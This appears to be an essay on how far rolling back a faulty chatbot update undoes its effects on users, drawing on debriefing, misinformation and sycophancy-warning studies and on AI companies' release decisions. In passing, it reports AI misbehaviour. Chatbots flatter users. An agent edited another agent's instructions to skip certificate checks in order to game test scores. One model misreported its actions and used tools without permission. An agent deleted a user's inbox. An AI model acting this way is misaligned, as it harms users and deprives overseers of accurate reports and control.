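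In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed people a video of a theft and then asked leading questions that included false details, such as a red jacket when the jacket was gray. About a week after an ordinary debriefing, some of the 373 participants in the first study still reported the false details. In the second study, with 439 participants, an enhanced debriefing that named and described the false details eliminated this effect.

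### How far the parallel with flattery goes

A sycophantic chatbot also gives people feedback that depends little on how well they did. A public statement that the chatbot had been too flattering, like the ones OpenAI made in 2025, resembles the ordinary debriefing because it discredits the praise in general without addressing any one person's case. The chatbot may also have given reasons for its praise, and users may keep believing those reasons after they discount the praise. For example, a user who was told that a business plan was brilliant because nobody else serves its market may still believe that the market is untapped.

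The experiment differs from the chatbot case in other ways. Random feedback contains no information, so participants should have ignored it completely. A flattering chatbot praises good plans as well as bad ones, so learning that it flattered everyone doesn't show that a particular plan is bad, and some lasting confidence may be justified. Ross and colleagues' participants also had little other evidence because the task was new to them, whereas a user who asks about their writing or their marriage has years of it. That should make a few days of praise easier to disregard.

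Delivery also differs, because participants in a laboratory hear the debriefing from the researcher who misled them, while many users will never read a company's blog post about a rollback. Users who do read it may not believe it. Greenspan and Loftus note that debriefed participants may suspect the researchers of setting them up for another deception.

### Corrected claims that keep their influence

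People also keep using false claims about the world after a correction, which researchers call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, described in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. They then read that there was no evidence against the company. Many still agreed that the company should take responsibility.

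Researchers can measure how well a correction works by comparing three groups: people who never saw the claim, people who saw only the claim, and people who saw both the claim and the correction. If their average belief in the claim, on a scale of 0 to 100, is 30, 70 and 50 respectively, the correction has lowered belief by 20 points, from 70 to 50. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) calls this the correction effect. It calls the remaining 20-point difference, between 50 and 30, the misinformation persistence effect, which corresponds to the residual effect after a rollback.

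Confusing persistence with correction has caused a dispute over whether corrections work at all. In a meta-analysis of misinformation about science, Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a negative sign and averaged it with correction, which would produce zero in the example above. Their average was close to zero (0.11 standard deviations), and they concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were unsuccessful on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average pools two different effects. Chan and Albarracín reply that debunking means removing a false belief, not just weakening it, and that most experiments measured only one of the two effects.

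Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated them and found a correction effect of 0.48 standard deviations and a persistence effect of 0.39. If both figures described the same people, corrections would have removed a little over half of the misinformation's influence:

share removed = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.39) = 55%

But only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, and Simmons warns against relying on either average because the studies differ so much. Chan and Albarracín also suspect that researchers leave studies that find little persistence unpublished, which would make the 0.39 too high. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020), an earlier meta-analysis not limited to science, covered 32 studies with 6,527 people. It found a much smaller remaining influence, a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard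 deviation.

Continued influence may be even weaker for claims about people, which matters because users often ask chatbots about someone they have quarreled with. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which participants read a claim about a person and then a retraction of it. The pooled results gave no conclusive evidence that the retracted claim still affected how much participants liked the person or what they inferred about the events. But the margins of error were wide, and none of the claims was about the participants themselves.

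### Warnings about a biased AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning keeps people from picking up an AI's errors. They reused their earlier task, in which people sort tissue samples first with a biased AI and then alone.

In the first experiment, 175 students began the task after reading that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample the AI misread, once people were working without it:

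| Experiment and warning | Warned | Not warned | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 7% | 19% | – |
| 1: "80% correct" | 13% | 19% | – |
| 2: general warning | 14% | 28% | – |
| 3: general warning | 15% | 24% | 6% |

Warned participants made fewer errors in all three experiments, but the difference in this phase was not significant in the first or third. In the second, the warning had a significant effect over the whole task. A rough pooling of the three experiments, using the "20% wrong" group from the first, gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5 points. A warning therefore probably reduces the errors people pick up from a biased AI.

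In the third experiment, warning participants removed about half of the AI's leftover effect but did not clearly eliminate it. The error rate of unwarned participants was 18 percentage points higher than that of people who never had the AI. The rate for warned participants was 9 points higher, at 15% compared with 6%, which is still more than double. Vicente and Matute emphasize that the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI. But their test corrected for a large number of comparisons, and the difference would have been just significant as a single planned comparison.

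In the third experiment, the warning barely reduced errors while the AI was still on. Warned participants got 32% of these samples wrong, unwarned participants 35%, and those without AI 4%. In the second experiment, the warning had cut errors during this phase from about 30% to 17%, so people had followed the AI less and had less to unlearn. If the warning's later benefit in the third experiment is real, it must have come from people dropping the AI's rule more readily once they were on their own, since they had followed the AI about as often. A company that tells users about a fault after a rollback would be hoping for the same effect.

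The warnings had less effect on the looser rule that some participants had learned. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of the evenly mixed samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 66% for unwarned participants, a difference that could be due to chance. The first experiment gave a similar result.

### Labels on a sycophantic chatbot

Warnings about flattery have been less effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that took their side. A control group saw no banner, while the other participants saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. The second added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when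 you are wrong". The third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The table shows how the two stronger labels changed people's answers after the chat, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Label about agreement | Label about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
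| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People trusted the labeled chatbot less than the unlabeled one, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues also found that people trusted advice less when it was labeled as an AI's, but were influenced by it about as much. So if announcing a rollback lowers users' trust in a chatbot, that is poor evidence that they have reconsidered what it told them.

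The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The labels affected participants' belief that they were in the right almost as much as their trust in the chatbot's performance, though only the effect on trust was statistically significant. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had decided in advance to treat effects below 0.15 as too small to matter. The margins of error for the effects on participants' belief that they were in the right extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the labels could still have had a modest benefit, just large enough to matter.

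### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that participants could check the tissue samples. A warning that the AI may be wrong gives people a reason to look at the cells, which is enough to find the right answer. Someone warned that a chatbot may be flattering them has no comparable way to find out who was to blame for a quarrel. They have only their own memory, which was probably biased in their favor before the chat began. This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by giving the same warning for both kinds of question.

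The studies also measured different things. Vicente and Matute's clearest result in the third experiment concerns new samples that people judged without the AI. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked about the conflict that the chatbot had just discussed, which is closer to the phase of the third experiment in which the AI was still labeling samples. The warning failed in that phase too. To make the studies comparable, researchers could ask people who had used a labeled chatbot to judge a new conflict alone.

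Each study did some testing of its warning's wording. Participants who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. Adding a statement about harm to the chatbot's label made no clear difference. A general warning helped in the second tissue experiment, so a lack of detail can't fully explain why the labels failed. Vicente and Matute's participants read the warning once before starting, whereas the chatbot's label stayed on the screen. No experiment has compared these two arrangements on the same task.

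Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest three further explanations, which they did not test. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the labels did not change that feeling. People may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that chatbots flatter them. Or a label may make users feel that they understand the system, and so rely on it more. The first explanation has some indirect support. In the three-week trial of a sycophantic chatbot, feeling understood was linked to much of the shift toward AI advice.

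### Notices after exposure

All the warnings described so far reached people before or during their use of the AI. A company can warn users in advance that any update may contain faults, but once it has found a particular fault and rolled back the update, it can only notify people who were already exposed.

Research outside AI disagrees on whether warnings work less well after people have seen misinformation. Greenspan and Loftus cite a review of memory experiments in which warnings before the misinformation generally worked better than warnings after it. Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis of corrections, *How to unring the bell* (2018), found the opposite. Rebuttals had a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.38) than forewarnings (0.16). One possible reason is that a rebuttal can address the particular claim, while a forewarning usually has to be general. A company's one advantage after a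 rollback is that it knows what the fault was. But the meta-analysis also found that corrections worked much less well against real misinformation (0.14) than against claims invented for an experiment (0.48).

Two experiments on AI persuasion gave participants a notice afterward, with very different results. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for a conspiracy theory, and participants then received a corrective debriefing. The debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book and then learned which products had been sponsored. They could still exchange their book for a cash bonus, but the share who kept it fell by only 3.2 points in one condition and 1.2 points in another, and the smaller drop was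 not statistically significant.

These results are compatible if the effect of a notice depends on whether it gives people a reason to change their mind. The debriefing about the conspiracy theory addressed the belief itself. A book isn't bad just because someone paid to promote it, and people who learned of the sponsorship may have kept their copies because they wanted to read them. A notice that a chatbot has been too flattering is more like the sponsorship notice, since it reveals a motive or a bias but leaves users to work out which answers were wrong.

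A more useful notice would identify the affected answers. The company could offer to rerun a user's requests from the faulty period on the restored version and show the old and new answers side by side. A user whose business plan got a 9 out of 10 would then see that the restored version gives it a 6, and why. This would resemble the debriefing that named the false details, but it would be less effective because the restored version also flatters users to some degree. The company would also have to go back through private conversations, which some users would find more disturbing than the original fault.

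A conversation might work better than a written notice. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump or the killing of Charlie Kirk talked with a model that argued against those beliefs. Their belief fell significantly more than among people who read a fact sheet or discussed something else. Some analyses, but not all, also suggested weaker belief in other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

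The restored chatbot might be a suitable way to deliver corrections. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, but in Sen and Lee's experiment, a bot's own correction reduced the false belief no more than a web page did. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well after a delay or after people have encountered the claim repeatedly. Both findings are reasons to notify users quickly, especially those who used the faulty version heavily.

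A notice can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. A warning left on the screen after a rollback could likewise make users reject good answers from the restored version. But Greenspan and Loftus describe research in which people who had been misled and then debriefed were less likely to fall for other fake news later, so a good notice might leave some users more careful than they were before the fault.

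Researchers could test a notice about flattery with a small addition to existing experiments. At the end of the label study, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues told all participants that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take their side and that its support was not an actual judgment. Participants had already rated who was in the right. Asking them to rate this again after the debriefing, and once more a week later, would show how much of the flattery's influence a specific explanation removes.

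## How far a release decision can count on a rollback

A company that can restore the old version of a chatbot within days has a reason to test less and launch sooner, if the rollback ends most of the harm. That depends on how long the effects on users last.

### The case for relying on rollbacks

A quick rollback reduces how long people use the faulty version and how many people encounter it. Someone who opens a chatbot once a week has a four-in-seven chance of using a version that stays up for four days, and is certain to use one that stays up for a week. Restoring a saved copy is also more predictable than writing a correction. In Wang and Qi's experiment, corrections never quite reproduced the original behavior.

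Real use also reveals faults that tests miss. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI wrote that it cannot predict every issue and that real use helps it spot subtle ones, such as changes in tone. It had also not fully recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Testers can only imitate the uses they know about, so another month of testing on familiar kinds of requests might still not have shown how flattery affects someone asking about their marriage.

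Delaying an update also harms users, because they go without its improvements in the meantime, and some updates fix faults that are worse than the ones they introduce. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, so a later release would have kept some people in crisis on the weaker model for longer.

Developers who argue that they can always roll back a release are assuming that someone will recognize the fault soon, which Anthropic found hard to do with Claude Code. They are also assuming that the earlier version is good enough to return to, but the one OpenAI restored in April 2025 still flattered people. Finally, they are assuming that the harm will stop once users are no longer exposed to the fault.

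### A formula for the total harm

A simple formula shows how much depends on that last assumption:

H = N(hT + r0τ)

H is the total harm and N is the number of exposed users. The average user suffers harm h per day during the T days of exposure. Some harm continues after the rollback, for example because a user still follows a rule that the faulty version taught them. This residual harm starts at r0 per day and decays exponentially, falling to 37% of its starting value after its mean lifetime, τ (tau).

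To derive the second term, we add up the residual harm over all the days after the rollback. On day t it is r0 × e^(−t/τ), so the sum is

∫ r0 e^(−t/τ) dt, from t = 0 to infinity = r0τ

This is the same total as if the harm had stayed at r0 for τ days and then stopped.

Let one unit be the harm that an average user suffers in one day with the faulty version, so that h = 1. Suppose the exposure lasts four days, the residual harm starts at 0.1 units per day, and its mean lifetime is 30 days. For each user:

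harm before the rollback = 1 × 4 = 4 units

harm after the rollback = 0.1 × 30 = 3 units

share that comes afterward = 3 / (4 + 3) = 43%

The residual harm is at most a tenth of the daily harm during the exposure, but it lasts much longer. If the company rolled the update back after two days and r0 stayed the same, the total would fall from 7 units to 5, a cut of 29% rather than 50%.

The values of r0 and τ are assumptions, since no study has measured them for a faulty chatbot. Other values give very different results for a four-day exposure:

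| Initial residual harm per day (r0) | Mean lifetime (τ) | Harm after the rollback | Share of the total | Cut from halving the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 days | 0.3 | 7% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 7 days | 0.7 | 15% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 30 days | 3 | 43% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 90 days | 9 | 69% | 15% |

With r0 at 0.1, more than half the harm comes after the rollback if the effect's lifetime, τ, exceeds 40 days. We can't tell from the three-month effect of the bug at Bing whether τ is that long, because even with a lifetime of 30 days, 5% of the initial effect would remain after three months.

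Two experiments outside AI give a rough idea of how large the second term can be. In Johnson and colleagues' study of display ads, carryover added 16% to the campaigns' effect on visits, so about 14% of the total effect came after the campaigns ended. In Allcott and colleagues' smartphone experiment, people who were paid to use social media less cut their use by about 1,180 minutes each during the three weeks of payments and by another 650 in the next six weeks. If the effect kept fading at the same rate, with a τ of about 46 days, the reduction after the payments ended would eventually reach 1,080 minutes, or 48% of the total reduction. The share of an effect that comes afterward can therefore be small or close to half, though neither of these effects is a harm done by a chatbot.

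### How the residual harm grows with exposure

Keeping r0 the same for every exposure cannot be right for very short ones. It would imply 3 units of harm even if the company withdrew the update before anyone had used it. The residual harm must grow with T, and the benefit of a faster rollback depends on how it grows. All the cases in this table start from the same 7 units after four days:

| Growth of the residual harm | r0 after four days | r0 after two days | Total harm after two days | Cut from halving the exposure |
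|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the same after two days as after four | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 29% |
| Fast at first: half its maximum after one day | 0.1 | 0.08 | 4.4 | 37% |
| In proportion to the exposure | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 50% |
| With the square of the exposure | 0.1 | 0.025 | 2.75 | 61% |

Different effects probably follow different rows. People in the tissue experiments learned the AI's wrong rule within one session, so a rollback on the second day would have come too late for many of them. Google's users learned to ignore bad ads over weeks, so over a few days the effect would grow roughly in proportion to exposure. Attachment to an AI companion might accelerate as people confide more in it, in which case a quick rollback would prevent a larger share of the harm than of the exposure.

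Confidence in rollbacks can also lead a company to launch more faulty updates. Suppose it tests less and launches two a year instead of one. To keep the yearly harm at 7 units per user, each update can cause at most 3.5. The company then has to roll back each update within two days instead of four if r0 grows in proportion to the exposure, or within half a day if r0 stays at 0.1.

The formula leaves out how harm is distributed. A slight harm to everyone counts the same as the ruin of a few people if the averages match, though most of us would not consider them equal. The formula also works best for one outcome at a time. For fact-checking, r0 could be negative, because some users check more after a bad experience, and that benefit should not cancel out someone else's breakdown.

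A permanent loss, such as a job someone quit on a chatbot's advice, counts in full toward h on the day it happens. A rollback only keeps T from growing and cannot reduce the first term after the fact.

### Smaller releases and comparison groups

A company can reduce N by giving an update to a small share of its users first. Suppose it gives the faulty update to 1% of them and takes two weeks to find the fault. Each exposed user suffers more harm than in the four-day case: 17 units if r0 stays the same, or 24.5 if r0 grows in proportion to the exposure. But the total harm is at least 96% lower than if everyone had used the update for four days.

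Starting with a small release works only if the company recognizes the fault during that release. The users in OpenAI's test of the April update liked it, so a longer trial with the same measures might only have made the company more confident. Rare crises would show up only in a large group. At one crisis per 10,000 users, a group of five million would include about 500 people in crisis, which might be enough to detect, but those people would already have been harmed.

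In a staged release, the first group to get an update takes a risk on behalf of the other users, usually without having been asked, while the others wait for any improvements. OpenAI's proposed "alpha" phase, in which interested users would opt in to test some updates, would address consent but wouldn't make the testers representative of all users. People who volunteer to test a chatbot probably like it more than most users do, and may be slower to complain about flattery.

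AI companies already stage some releases, though not necessarily to study the effects on users. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Customers selected by officials or a company are not a random group, so comparing them with everyone else would reveal little about the model's effects. In September, OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. But on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the service for outside developers, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

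If the first users are chosen at random, a staged release also provides a comparison group of users who haven't had the update, but only until the last stage. To keep a comparison group after that, the company can leave, say, a random 1% of users on the old version for three months. It then has to run and maintain two versions, and these users wait longer for any improvements. If the company rolls the update back, the extra expense ends immediately because everyone is on the old version again.

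Even a random comparison group can be affected by the fault. Screenshots of ChatGPT's absurd praise spread widely in April 2025, so people who had never used the update could have lost trust in the product. The difference between the groups would then understate the damage to trust. It would still be a good measure of effects that require personal use, such as a changed habit.

### Work after the rollback

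Estimating r0 and τ and checking whether the effect fades exponentially takes at least three measurements, for instance one day, four weeks and twelve weeks after the rollback. Visits and prompts can be counted from usage logs at little expense. Measuring trust and beliefs requires surveys, which many people ignore, and measuring unaided skill requires paying people to do a task without the chatbot.

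The larger obstacle may be that a company has little to gain from finding out whether a rollback undoes the effects on users. If it finds a lasting effect, anyone who wants to sue can use that as evidence. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a process for correcting models after release that ends with recovery and follow-up, and lists potential harm to the company among the disincentives. An outside research group could take the measurements instead, but it would need access to private usage data.

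Notifying exposed users takes less work than running a study. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, a warning removed about half of a biased AI's leftover effect, though warnings about flattery have had less effect. If a notice on the day of the rollback halved the residual harm in the worked example, it would prevent 1.5 of the 7 units of harm, or 21%, which is not far below the 29% prevented by rolling back two days sooner. A notice sent ten days later could prevent only 1.1 units, because some of the residual harm would already have happened. A notice will also make some users worry needlessly or distrust good answers.

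Users also need to know that an update happened. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it gave too little detail in its release notes about what had changed. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. This takes very little effort and lets users connect a week of strange advice with a particular version.

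The company should also check what the faulty version stored. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one AI agent rewrote another's instructions to improve its test scores. Some test tasks used websites with security certificates that no outside authority had issued, so the first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect users from impostor sites. Later versions of the second agent inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks. Further rounds of improvement on clean tests did not remove the instruction, so a company can't assume that further use after a rollback will correct a chatbot's memories.

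Deleting every memory saved during the exposure would also erase useful ones, such as a record of a food allergy. An automated search for suspicious memories would keep more of the useful ones but will miss some of the bad ones. The company can instead show each user the memories from those days and let them choose which to keep. This protects their privacy but takes their time, and users who enjoyed the flattery may keep the memories that encourage it.

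### When to test longer before launch

The formula gives a rough rule for when a longer test is worth the delay. Suppose an update has a probability p of containing a serious fault, and a further test would catch a share q of such faults. Waiting D days costs each user the update's benefit, b per day. The test is worthwhile if

p × q × (hT + r0τ) > b × D

If an update has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and a two-week test would catch half of such faults, the test prevents an average of 0.35 units of harm per user, using the 7 units from the worked example. The test is worth the delay if the update's benefit is less than 0.025 units per user per day. A company that counted only the 4 units of harm before the rollback would set that limit at 0.014 and launch some updates too early.

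Stricter tests therefore make the most sense for changes whose effects last, such as changes to how a chatbot judges people's work or responds when they confide in it. Developers can rely more on a rollback for an update that only makes answers wordier. But side effects are hard to predict. OpenAI's engineers wanted to make better use of feedback and memory, and their update unintentionally made the model flatter users.

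Testing for lasting effects would also take longer than most current tests. SecureBio, an outside group that examined GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks, got access to the model on October 26, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). A four-week trial with users and a four-week follow-up would have taken more than twice as long. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so an eight-week trial of each would have taken up most of the time between them.

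Tests with simulated users are faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users, tests of deception toward users, and a forecast of misbehavior based on a simulation of the company's own coding work. Such tests can catch a model that flatters or deceives. They can't predict how a real person will feel or act a month later, but that prediction isn't needed if the tests keep the fault from reaching users.

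### OpenAI's release decisions

After the April rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to decide launches. It also promised to act on indirect measures or testers' impressions even when an A/B test looked good. Under this rule, the expert testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

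OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because of the model's behavior, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Pearl (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model had become less likely to give up on tasks but worse in two other ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the assigned task and persisting when it gets difficult.

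A rollback would have been a poor substitute for this decision. Pearl mentions an AI agent that deleted a researcher's entire inbox without permission. Restoring an earlier model does not repair that kind of damage. Faults are also harder to notice when a model misreports its own actions, which lengthens T. Users who believed the model's reports might have stopped checking its work, and that habit could continue after the model is replaced.

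The decision's downside was moderate. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, and in practice users waited for a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which arrived two to seven weeks after the planned October release, depending on which day OpenAI had in mind. Rojas reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 would have offered the same gains, customers went without them for a few weeks.

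The decision fits the 2025 commitment, but OpenAI had other reasons for caution. In August, it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In mid-September, it disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). According to NPR, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before the cancellation. We can't tell whether it would have blocked a model just for being too flattering if it hadn't had these other concerns.

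### Safety frameworks and legal duties

OpenAI's written rules are strictest about catastrophes. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. If the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced it. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An update that made a model flatter its users could conceivably cause $1 billion in losses, which is $2 each for 500 million users, but those losses would come from millions of separate bad decisions, which don't look much like a single incident.

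The framework's closest category to effects on users' beliefs is harmful manipulation, which mainly covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand. This makes sense for propaganda campaigns, because the harm depends on who uses the model and how. But when the model itself misleads users, monitoring finds the problem only after people have been exposed. If the effects last, monitoring has to be combined with small releases and follow-up.

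The framework describes how OpenAI detects incidents, investigates their cause, scope and impact, and contains them. OpenAI then works on longer-term solutions and may review what it has learned. Containment could include restoring an earlier model, and an investigation of impact could include the people affected, but the incident procedure does not specifically require a rollback or a follow-up with users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, likewise combines safeguards from training to deployment with incident response and disclosure.

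When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework, it said the document explains how the company's practices fit emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. The framework commits OpenAI to reporting incidents to the authorities on time when the law requires it. Beyond that, the company considers whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", which leaves notices to users largely to its own judgment.

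Consumer protection or product liability law may require more than a company includes in its own summary of its duties. The coordinated lawsuits in California could help clarify what OpenAI owes people who say GPT-4o harmed them. But having to compensate people after a lawsuit is very different from having to check on every exposed user after a rollback, including those who never realized anything was wrong.
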